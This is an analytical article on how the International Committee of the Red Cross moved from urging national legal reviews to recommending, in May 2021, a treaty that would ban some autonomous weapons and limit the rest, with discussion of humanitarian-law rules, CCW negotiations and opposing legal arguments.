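# How the International Committee of the Red Cross came to call for a treaty on autonomous weapons

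## The ICRC, the law of war and autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. It protects and assists the victims of armed conflict and promotes the law that limits how armies fight. Since 2011 it has publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. For several years it asked states to review such weapons under existing law and said it was not calling for a ban. In May 2021 it recommended a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

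The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) describe the ICRC as an association under the Swiss Civil Code, founded in 1863. It has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves. It nevertheless has a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. States gave it its mandate through the Geneva Conventions and later agreements, and the ICRC therefore distinguishes itself from intergovernmental bodies, such as the UN's agencies, and from non-governmental organisations. Because it is not a state, it cannot join an arms treaty or vote on one. It is not a campaign group either, and campaigners were asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons years before it did. Its statutes commit it to neutrality and task it with preparing developments in the law of war.

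### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, restricts how the parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. It binds both aggressor and defender. The main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

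Distinction is the most basic of these rules. Fighters may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the international lawyer Buchan (2026) gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling in a dense wood and fires blindly into it. This is probably an indiscriminate attack and therefore unlawful. But if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an attack coming from that wood, the same shots are probably lawful.

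Whether an object is a lawful target can change from hour to hour. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature". A hotel or a bridge becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, and only while attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 reissued in March 2026, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry troops to the front. The enemy may attack the vehicle while it is being used this way, but not afterwards.

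The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a bomb that destroyed a single army lorry but also brought down a full apartment block beside it would kill dozens of people, and it is hard to see how any commander could defend that. Bombing the same lorry on an empty road would not raise this problem. The law supplies no formula or ratio, so commanders have to make the comparison themselves before the attack, using the information they can reasonably get.

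Precautions in attack apply even where the expected harm is not excessive. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. This includes choosing weapons with that aim, giving warnings where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack when the facts change. If bombing a railway bridge at three in the morning, when no passenger trains run, would achieve as much as bombing it at noon, a commander who can wait until then should do so. If a crowded train appears anyway, the commander must stop the strike if that is still possible.

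Combatants are also protected once they are *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. A rifleman who is firing is a lawful target but stops being one if he falls unconscious seconds later. Surrender can be hard to recognise, even for people. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed signal for it: Canada and the United States are among the states that treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

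Under the Martens clause, people in cases that no specific treaty rule covers are still protected by principles that derive from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It appears in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention on land war and again in Additional Protocol I.

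How much legal force the clause has on its own is disputed. On one view, which Buchan traces to two dissenting judges in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it is a free-standing obligation, so a weapon could be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or public conscience. That would be a strong argument against machines that kill people no human has selected. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading and regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States took a similar position in 2015, telling other governments that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

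### Legal review of new weapons

Unlike the rules on attack, which bind people who are already fighting, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies in peacetime as well as in war. It obliges every state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's conclusion.

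The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from April 2021, sets out the steps for reviewing a weapon. The reviewer first checks for a specific ban, such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. If none applies, the reviewer asks whether, under the general rules, the weapon's normal or expected use would cause unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting environmental damage, or would strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Where neither treaty nor custom answers the question, the ICRC wants reviewers to consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Reviewers also consider other law that binds the state, such as human rights law.

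A review can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it on the condition that commanders use it only in the circumstances where it is accurate. A later modification that changes how the weapon functions requires a new review, which is awkward for any system whose software keeps learning after its release.

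Few states are known to carry out these reviews. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2017), could identify very few with a formal mechanism. Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, put the figure at fewer than thirty in a 2016 briefing, and Buchan repeats a 2019 count of fewer than twenty. These figures are old and don't quite agree, and some states may review weapons without announcing it. Still, the treaty has more than 170 parties, so Buchan's inference that many of them probably neglect the duty seems fair. The United States and Israel, which have no obligation under Article 36, do conduct reviews, but the United States describes its own as policy and denies that the article reflects customary law.

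Secrecy also makes the quality of reviews hard to judge. States don't have to publish their reviews and usually classify them, and no international body checks them. The campaign group Article 36, which was seeking a ban, found no evidence that a review had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. This is only limited evidence that reviews fail, because a government could have rejected a weapon in secret. Still, nobody outside the ministries concerned can show that the system works.

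States also have no common standard for reviewing weapons. The treaty prescribes no procedure. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* describes a guide that the ICRC drew up in 2006 with experts from ten countries, but the guide is not binding. The ICRC holds that each state needs at least a permanent, mandatory procedure, while Buchan thinks an ad hoc committee or even a single qualified official can satisfy the article. Only some states test weapons against human rights law. Two governments could therefore review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. A few states have become more open about their reviews. Australia has published its guide, and France has proposed that states exchange their procedures and agree on best practice.

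### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems. In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC defined them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention (ICRC, 2021). It calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not bring a weapon under the definition, and neither does sophisticated software that only recommends targets to an officer. Artificial intelligence is not required, so even a crude mechanical device can qualify.

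Some warships have guns that defend against incoming missiles. When a sailor switches such a gun to automatic mode, it fires at any approaching object whose radar signature, speed and course match those of a missile. Under the ICRC's definition, the gun is then an autonomous weapon, even though an operator supervises it and can stop it, because being able to veto a strike is different from choosing the target. When automatic mode is off and a sailor selects each target, the same gun falls outside the definition.

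A loitering weapon that homes on radars is also an autonomous weapon. Its crew launches it towards an area without choosing a particular radar, and it circles there until its receiver picks up the right kind of emissions, then dives on the source. The weapon is not autonomous if an operator watching a video feed picks the target, and neither is a missile that locks on to a tank its gunner has already selected.

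The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons covers landmines, the case most likely to surprise a newcomer. A soldier lays the mine and leaves, and the weight of a person or vehicle sets it off, perhaps years later. In 2021 the ICRC wrote only that others had described mines as crude autonomous weapons. In its more recent paper, the ICRC itself counts them as autonomous weapons, except for mines that a soldier detonates by command. Including mines gives the debate a precedent, since states have been making rules for them since 1907.

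The remotely controlled sentry gun falls just outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human still has to authorise the force. Some armies have placed such guns at borders and military bases. The software detects a person and selects that person as a target, but the gun fires only when a distant operator gives the order. But the operator may do little more than confirm the software's choice, and the ICRC says a software upgrade or a change of military doctrine would be enough to remove the operator. Manufacturers had already offered versions that fire on their own.

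So the definition covers equipment that navies have used for decades, but one press of a button is enough to exclude a weapon. The definition's breadth probably helps explain why the ICRC has proposed banning certain kinds of autonomous weapon and regulating the others, rather than banning them all.

The ship's gun, the radar-hunter and the mine all leave a gap between the human decision and the strike. The user activates the weapon with a target profile, a general set of sensor indicators such as a heat signature, a shape, a weight or a type of radio emission. After that, whatever matches the profile triggers the strike. Suppose a crew launches a radar-hunting weapon at nine in the morning to search a valley for two hours. The crew knows the profile, the area and the time limit, but not whether the weapon will strike at ten past nine beside an empty field or at ten to eleven beside a clinic,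 which of several radars it will hit, or whether a civilian transmitter will match the profile. An artillery crew, by contrast, chooses where and when its shell lands, even though it may not see the target.

The user's uncertainty about the strikes varies a good deal. In 2021 the ICRC wrote without qualification that the user does not choose "or even know" the specific target and the precise time or place. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) wrote in the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that users "will not necessarily know", and the ICRC's newer paper has "likely will not know". The softer wording seems more accurate. A captain who turns on missile defence for ten minutes in an empty sea can foresee almost everything the guns might hit, while a soldier who lays a mine on a path can foresee very little. The uncertainty grows with the area, the length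 of time and the number of other nearby objects that could fit the profile. In every case, though, the user has to judge at activation whether the strikes will be lawful, based on assumptions about circumstances that may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States have mostly argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The convention is a framework, and the restrictions are in its protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States can add protocols as weapons change, and in 1995 they adopted the one on blinding lasers before any army had fielded such weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a further protocol.

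The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This rule keeps the big military powers in the convention. When most states came to see the CCW's restrictions on anti-personnel mines as too weak, they agreed on a complete ban outside the convention in 1997. Several of the big military powers have never joined it.

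States put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016, where diplomats, specialists and organisations such as the ICRC exchanged views without negotiating any rules. Because the mandate was short, the ICRC's *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), a statement from that November, urged states to extend the talks into the following year. The review conference of 2016 then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began meeting in 2017. The group also works by consensus, and it can only make recommendations to the parties to the convention, who decide. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles from the group's work, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons.

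The group held its final session before the Seventh Review Conference from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The conference, held in November, worked by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding.

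## From national legal reviews to a call for binding rules, 2011 to 2021

Until May 2021, the ICRC also left open whether rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. It had asked governments for other things, which are easy to confuse with a treaty.

An organisation concerned about a weapon can ask states to review it nationally, to suspend its development or use for a time (a moratorium), to agree on limits, to write binding rules, or to ban it altogether. Agreed limits and binding rules are the easiest to confuse. If governments decided that no radar-hunting weapon should search for longer than two hours, they could put that limit in a treaty, announce it in a political declaration or adopt it as shared military practice. Only the treaty would legally bind them, so a government can favour limits but oppose a treaty.

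| Possible request to states | The ICRC's position, 2011 to May 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| National legal reviews | Supported throughout, but from April 2015 not as a sufficient answer |
| Moratorium | Not requested, as it said in April 2015 and April 2016 |
| Agreed limits in any form | Requested from November 2015, and plainly from April 2016 |
| Binding rules | One possibility among several until 12 May 2021, then recommended |
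| Total ban | Not requested; in 2021 it recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapon |

### Questions rather than demands, 2011 to 2014

The ICRC first raised autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, in a report on the law of war for a conference with states and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. According to its later summary (ICRC, 2014), the ICRC called on states to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues carefully before developing and deploying these weapons, but did not commit them to a particular outcome.

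To learn more, the ICRC brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists, from 26 to 28 March 2014. The states included China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Some thought existing international humanitarian law was sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new norm requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase that still had no clear meaning.

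They agreed more about the technology. The ICRC reported general acknowledgement that software could not make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require, and probably would not be able to in the foreseeable future. One speaker pointed out that a developer could nevertheless already make a weapon that selected and attacked targets fully autonomously, provided its user would accept a high rate of failures and accidents.

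In May the ICRC took the results to the first CCW meeting of experts. Its statement there, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), ends with six questions for governments. One is whether armed forces could do the same jobs by remote control, in which case they might not need autonomy. Another is what governments could learn from existing weapons about acceptable levels of human control. On this question, the ICRC suggested that states share their legal reviews. The ICRC took no position on a ban, a moratorium or new law.

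The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems*, a question-and-answer document from the same period, comes closer to calling for a moratorium. It cautioned against using these weapons unless respect for IHL could be guaranteed. Unlike a moratorium, which would temporarily stop every state whatever the merits of a particular weapon, this caution left each state free to go ahead once it was satisfied that its own weapon could be used lawfully. A legal review is already supposed to establish roughly that.

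### Why the ICRC did not ask for a ban in 2015

The ICRC gave its clearest refusal to call for a ban at the second CCW meeting of experts, on 13 April 2015. In its opening statement, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), it wished "to recall" that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". "Recall" implies that it had said so before, although its statement to the same forum in May 2014 contains no such sentence.

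Most of the reasons the ICRC gave concerned what it did not yet know. Governments had no common understanding of what an autonomous weapon was, so it was unclear what a ban would prohibit. The ICRC also wanted the discussion to start from weapons that existed or were close to deployment rather than distant hypotheticals, and it asked the states that had them to explain what limits they imposed. It stressed that its thinking "continues to evolve" as it learned more about the technology, its military purposes and the problems it raised.

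The ICRC's account of sentry guns suggests that this uncertainty was real. At the 2014 meeting, speakers said that some of these guns had autonomous modes. In its report for the December 2015 conference, the ICRC listed them among weapons already in use with autonomy in their critical functions. Four months later, in a paper setting out its views, the ICRC (2016) wrote that the guns in use "apparently" remained under remote control when they opened fire. The ICRC was still finding out which weapons met its own definition, so it had good reason not to propose a treaty on them yet.

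The ICRC held back from calling for a ban even though it did not consider the weapons harmless or the law adequate. In its April 2015 statement it expressed "serious doubts" that they could comply with IHL except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. It also asked whether it could ever be acceptable for a machine to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. It did not argue that a ban would be a mistake.

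### Legal reviews and the claim of "since 2015"

Some governments at that meeting thought national legal reviews were the right way to deal with the problem. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2015) records that Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed to them in the opening debate. William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, two of the three invited speakers on international law, argued that existing IHL was sufficient, rejected a ban and a moratorium, and suggested concentrating on reviews. The United States proposed that, as an interim step, states agree on a document describing a sound review process.

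The third speaker was Kathleen Lawand, the head of the ICRC's arms unit. According to Wareham, Lawand encouraged every state to conduct reviews but said there were too many issues to leave to reviews alone, partly because states might apply the law inconsistently. Wareham may not have been neutral, since she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban. But her report also quotes the ICRC's closing statement of 17 April, which said that encouraging reviews was "not a substitute" for considering "possible policy and other options at the international level". Article 36, another campaign member, had told the meeting on 15 April that it agreed with the ICRC on this.

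So by April 2015 the ICRC had decided that reviews were necessary but not enough, though it may not yet have been asking for agreed limits. In its position of May 2021, reprinted as ICRC (2022), it wrote that it had urged states to establish internationally agreed limits "since 2015", but its April 2015 statements don't fully support this. In the opening statement it asked governments to agree on a framework for deciding what makes human control adequate, and in the closing one it asked them to consider options for addressing the limits to autonomy. Both requests point towards limits, but a government could have met either without accepting any.

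The evidence from the autumn is stronger. In the conference report, published in October, the ICRC said that advances in military robotics now called for "concrete steps" by states to keep force under human control. It suggested that experience with existing weapons could show where the limits of autonomy should lie. In November it made two statements to the annual CCW meeting. In its general statement, the ICRC welcomed attention to legal reviews but did not mention limits on autonomy. In the other, which dealt only with autonomous weapons, it urged states to look for agreement "on where to fix the limits" when weapons select and attack targets autonomously, as quoted by the campaign group Article 36 (2016).

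With that wording, the ICRC assumed there should be limits and asked states to agree on them. The claim of "since 2015" is therefore fair for November 2015 but somewhat overstated for April. The ICRC did not ask in any of these texts for the limits to be law. It came closest in the conference report, where it wrote that new military technologies in general might "ultimately" raise the question of whether states needed to clarify IHL or develop new rules.

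### Limits but no ban, 2016 to 2018

On 15 and 16 March 2016 the ICRC held a second expert meeting, with 20 states, in Versoix, near Geneva. It wanted to tie the legal and ethical debate more closely to weapons that engineers were building. The paper that followed in April explains why some existing autonomous weapons had seemed tolerable. A missile-defence gun, for example, performs a single task against incoming objects, within a fixed area and for a limited time, and an operator can switch it off. The ICRC thought these constraints made the results fairly predictable, but expected predictability to fall as weapons became more mobile, adapted their own behaviour or operated in swarms. Torpedoes that wait underwater for long periods were already a difficult case because operators have trouble communicating with them.

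In the same paper the ICRC compared three options for states: strengthening national reviews, defining the problematic weapons and setting limits on those, or working out what human control the law and ethics require and deriving the limits from that. It preferred to start from human control, with better reviews "in parallel". It added that the second and third options might in the end identify the same systems for "possible regulation or prohibition".

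In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to the CCW experts on 11 April, the ICRC said it "has called on States to set limits on autonomy". It asked them to decide at their review conference that December to focus future work on where the limits lay. About a week later, Lawand gave the keynote at a London meeting of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign for a ban. The ICRC's article on the event, *Autonomous weapons systems*, reports that she praised the campaign for raising awareness but told her hosts, "We are not calling for an outright ban". She instead asked states to be more transparent about their new weapons.

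The ICRC's language became firmer when the talks became formal. Its *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement to the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, said that states "must now work to establish limits". In 2018 the ICRC told the group that its overall purpose should be to agree on such limits, and that exchanging experience of legal reviews would complement this work. In a news release that November, *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC called for "strong, practical and future-proof limits" but still did not say whether they should be law.

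Meanwhile the ICRC was filling the gaps it had pointed to in 2015. In April 2018 it published a report on ethics that treated the moral question separately from the legal one. This separation mattered for the later call for binding rules, because if ethical requirements go beyond legal ones, better compliance with existing law cannot meet them all. The report also found the moral concern strongest where a weapon targets people, which gave the ICRC grounds for treating such weapons differently from those that strike missiles or radars. In June 2018 the ICRC met independent specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence and drew on their experience of civilian autonomous systems to understand what human control involves technically (ICRC, 2019).

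### The March 2019 statement

In March 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts was considering a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, guidelines or codes of conduct, and better implementation of existing law, including national reviews. The ICRC (2019) chose none of these. It said that existing IHL rules already limit autonomy but "do not provide all the answers", for instance on how much human supervision a weapon needs or how much unpredictability is tolerable. It also repeated that legal reviews were no substitute for internationally agreed limits. In its view, better implementation alone was therefore no longer enough, but a declaration or a code of conduct still could be.

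The ICRC had also become less tentative about new law. In 2015 it had written that new technologies might one day raise the question of whether the law needed developing. Now it said that the group's debates had shown "serious questions" about whether existing IHL was clear enough, or whether states needed to clarify it or develop "new law". It also suggested that public conscience might demand prohibitions on particular types of weapon, such as those that target people.

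The ICRC's comments on the campaigners' proposal help explain why it never called for a total ban. Many states thought that weapons beyond any human control would almost certainly be unlawful by nature, and the ICRC agreed. But it wanted a standard that would also apply to current and emerging weapons, most of which remain under some human control. A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would not cover, for example, a loitering weapon that a crew supervises loosely over a large area. The ICRC asked whether states might instead rule out autonomous weapons in general but allow exceptions, or require meaningful human control over all of them and prohibit specific kinds. Its recommendations two years later look much more like the second option.

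In November 2019 the ICRC was still leaving the legal form of any limits to governments. *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), its statement to the annual CCW meeting, said states must decide whether limits should come "through policies, standards or new legally binding rules". It asked whether weapons designed to use force against people were acceptable at all, whether weapons aimed at objects were acceptable where civilians were at risk, and what limits could deal with unpredictability. Looking ahead to the 2021 review conference, the ICRC urged states to act before military technology overtook their deliberations.

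In June 2020, the ICRC and SIPRI published a study on how to put human control into practice. It grouped possible measures into controls on the weapon's use, such as limits on its types of target, area and running time; controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out; and controls on how the operator and machine interact, such as supervision and the ability to intervene. The study left open whether states should adopt these as rules, standards or best practice. Diplomats had been using the term "human control" since 2014 without agreeing on its meaning, and the study gave them a list of measures that could be drafted into obligations. In 2021, the ICRC included many of these measures in its proposed limits on the autonomous weapons it did not seek to prohibit.

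### The announcement of May 2021

On 12 May 2021, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, announced in an online briefing that the organisation now recommended that states adopt legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer called this "an important development" in the organisation's analysis and recommendations. The next day, Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) quoted his hope that public backing for new rules would help spur "political action at the international level".

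The ICRC explained its timing partly by trends in technology. Armed forces were interested in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas and for longer periods, often with less supervision. Limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision, had made the older weapons predictable, so the concern follows directly from the ICRC's work in 2016. But the ICRC had warned since 2015 that future weapons might not have these constraints, and the trend alone doesn't explain why it changed its recommendation in 2021 rather than, say, 2019.

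The ICRC also saw states' views converging. States did largely agree that humans must keep control over the use of force, though the ICRC had reported broad agreement on this as early as 2015. But they had not agreed on the need for a treaty. Wareham noted in 2015 that Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had each said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, and that none of them supported any new law. The convergence gave the ICRC reason to think that states might listen, but it was weak evidence that they would accept binding rules.

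The Sixth Review Conference of the CCW was due in December 2021, so governments had seven months to consider the ICRC's May recommendation. Maurer repeated the call to the delegates in a recorded message, published as *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (Maurer, 2021). The conference is a good explanation for the month of the announcement but a weaker one for its substance, because when the ICRC faced a review conference in December 2016, it asked only for further work on limits.

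The reason that best fits the earlier record is that the ICRC had finished its own analysis. In 2015 it declined to call for a ban because its thinking was still evolving and it lacked a clear picture of the weapons. By the end of 2020 it had held two expert meetings with states, consulted roboticists, published on ethics and worked out practical measures of control with SIPRI. It was now much less uncertain, and could say which weapons it wanted to prohibit and how to limit the others.

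These are the reasons the ICRC chose to publish, and the public record has no minutes or internal drafts to compare them with. It does not show when the leadership first considered recommending a treaty, who opposed it, or how much particular governments or campaigners influenced the decision. The ICRC may have decided in early 2021, or it may have decided much earlier and waited for a good moment to announce it.

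On the published evidence, the ICRC's call for binding rules in May 2021 was the last of several steps rather than a reversal. The ICRC had never told states that existing law was enough, and in 2015 it had said only that it was not calling for a ban "at this time". It did not call for a total ban in 2021 either, though the Human Rights Watch headline may suggest that it did. But the 2021 call was a much larger step than the earlier ones. Almost everything the ICRC had said up to 2020 was equally consistent with recommending a political declaration, so a government that had followed its statements closely could have expected firmer limits without expecting a treaty.

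## Why the ICRC concluded that existing law is not enough

The ICRC gave its reasons for wanting a treaty in a background paper to its May 2021 position. It did not argue that autonomous weapons fall outside IHL. In its view IHL already restricts all of them and prohibits some, so it had to explain why states should write new rules as well. The ICRC's argument runs roughly like this:

1. IHL places its duties on people, not on weapons.
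2. To fulfil those duties, people have to make judgements about the particular attack.
3. Someone who does not know what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when or where, is less able to make those judgements.
4. States disagree about how much human control the law therefore requires.
5. Some objections to these weapons are ethical, and full compliance with IHL would not remove them.
6. States should therefore adopt binding rules that clarify the existing law and add to it.

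The disagreement among states is the main argument for clarifying the law. Adding to the law needs a further argument, either the ethical objections or evidence that the risk of violations is too high to leave to commanders' judgement.

### Judging a strike in advance

Both sides accept that IHL binds people. Additional Protocol I addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Trumbull (2020) argues in *Autonomous Weapons* that existing law can regulate these weapons, but agrees that people cannot delegate their legal obligations to machines.

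These judgements can be subtle. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he is stealing them for personal gain, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. In both cases, a sensor would register a man carrying rifles. Sensor data may also look much the same whether a soldier is laying down a rifle to surrender or is about to raise it to fire.

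The 2025 paper also sets out the ICRC's view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates it, because that is the last moment at which a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. The user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout its area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. The CCW's amended protocol on mines gives its reading some support, because several of the protocol's rules on attack apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

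*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article from December 2025, makes the opposing case in detail. It mainly argues that distinction governs how soldiers use weapons, not the weapons themselves. Suppose an army uses autonomous anti-tank weapons where civilians are driving heavy construction vehicles, which the weapons may mistake for tanks. This could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and software can recognise raised hands. Pilots and artillery crews often cannot tell that an enemy is wounded either, and the law does not prohibit air strikes or artillery for that reason.

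Some of this is compatible with the ICRC's view, since the ICRC also distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from lawful weapons that someone uses indiscriminately. But the two would disagree about the construction vehicles. For the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, so the commander does not get to weigh harm against advantage. The article treats the same mistakes as a risk the commander may weigh. Both are careful readings of the same treaty, so their opposite answers to a fairly ordinary question support the ICRC's claim that the law needs clarifying, whichever is right.

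The comparison with pilots and artillery crews is harder for the ICRC to answer. A crew that shells a trench will also hit men who are already wounded. But the crew has reason to think the trench is in use now, while the user of an autonomous weapon may have made that assumption hours earlier. If the weapon is active for only ten minutes, the difference is small. The ICRC's 2025 paper makes a separate argument about scale. If an army attacked people with swarms of weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury, the weapons might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter.

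### Whether existing law and national reviews are enough

According to Trumbull, most major military powers oppose new rules because they think existing IHL can regulate new weapons. They also say that autonomy may make weapons more discriminating. Trumbull adds that a ban would be hard to verify because private companies are developing much of the technology and it has civilian uses.

In October 2025 the ICRC wrote that its recommendations are grounded in existing IHL, and that a rigorous legal review should already produce many of the limits it wants. It still wanted a treaty because existing IHL leaves some questions unanswered, as it had said in 2019, and because states "hold different views" about what the law requires.

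Suppose two states buy the same loitering weapon. One concludes that IHL requires an operator who can cancel each strike, so it fits a data link. The other concludes that a careful choice of area and time is enough, so it leaves the link out. Neither can easily show that the other is breaking the law, but a treaty could settle for both whether an operator must be able to cancel each strike.

This is probably the ICRC's best argument, because it does not depend on how well the technology works. But states that disagree about the existing law may disagree about a new treaty for the same reasons, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

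### Agency and dignity

The ethical premise comes from the ICRC's 2018 report on ethics, which it drew on in 2021. People have moral responsibilities that guide their actions, while a weapon has none, however sophisticated. Someone who deliberates before killing is responsible for the death and has at least recognised the victim as a human being. When a sensor reading triggers the strike, nobody has considered that particular victim. The ICRC regards this as a loss of human agency and of the victim's dignity.

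An autonomous weapon also removes the possibility of restraint. A sniper can lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a stream, but might decide not to. An autonomous weapon would fire if the soldier matched its target profile. IHL permits the shot, so better compliance with IHL would not resolve this objection.

In 2018 the ICRC wrote that these concerns could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" autonomous weapons that target people. By 2021 it had recommended prohibiting them.

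The argument from dignity may cover more weapons than the ICRC intends. A weapon that strikes tanks by their heat signature kills the crew without anyone having considered them as individuals. The ICRC and SIPRI acknowledged in their 2020 study that the ethical concerns could extend to inhabited military targets. In 2021 the ICRC answered that the concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but are "most acute" when the weapon targets people directly. This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but dignity alone does not explain why it belongs there. The legal argument explains it better, because a tank generally remains a military objective, while a soldier can become protected within seconds.

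In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC excludes ethics and the Martens clause from its analysis. It still mentions ethics as a reason to ban weapons that target people, but relies mostly on the risk of violating IHL.

### Human errors and machine errors

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, object that the ICRC's position assumes human soldiers can reliably comply with IHL. They describe a case from Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and, because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass, mistook the group for men. They killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

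The article also cites broader evidence of human error. Friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. Machines do not get tired or frightened, and Trabucco and Heller think they will eventually identify targets better than soldiers in at least some situations. If so, they argue, a ban would mean choosing more deaths just so that humans do the killing.

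Their evidence about people is much better than their evidence about machines. Their main example of machine recognition is a security scanner that identifies weapons on people passing through a doorway, with nearly 95 percent accuracy, and a battlefield is a much harder setting. They call their own analysis "impressionistic" and accept that machine judgement lags behind human judgement. But they treat whether machines judge better than people as an empirical question, and poor performance by today's weapons would not show that later ones will also do worse than people.

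The ICRC had already replied to this kind of objection in 2021. It said the right comparison is between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, rather than between humans and machines.

An autonomous weapon can also be compared with a drone operator who sits safely far away, has the same cameras and recognition software, and checks each target before firing. This is a better comparison than one with a frightened soldier in a field, because it shows how much of the machine's supposed advantage an army could get without autonomy. In the Afghan case, such an operator could have watched the group for another ten minutes.

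But the new comparison does not settle which side is right. The ICRC went on to say that the way autonomous weapons function makes the existing difficulties worse, but this does not follow. Suppose that five in a hundred attacks wrongly strike civilians when operators choose each target, and that two in a hundred do when an autonomous weapon is used in the same conditions. The users of the autonomous weapon would know less about each strike but would wrongly strike civilians less often. These numbers are invented, and the true rate might well be lower for the operators, but the ICRC offered no figures to show that it is.

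The ICRC's claim that autonomy weakens "precision and accuracy" also depends on what precision means. Autonomy need not make a weapon less likely to hit the point it aims at. If jamming cuts the data link, an autonomous weapon can still steer itself onto a vehicle, while a remotely controlled one might miss. The ICRC has a stronger case if precision means hitting what the commander intended to hit, since an autonomous weapon can accurately strike the wrong vehicle. Even then, the loss of precision may be large in a city but close to zero in an empty sea.

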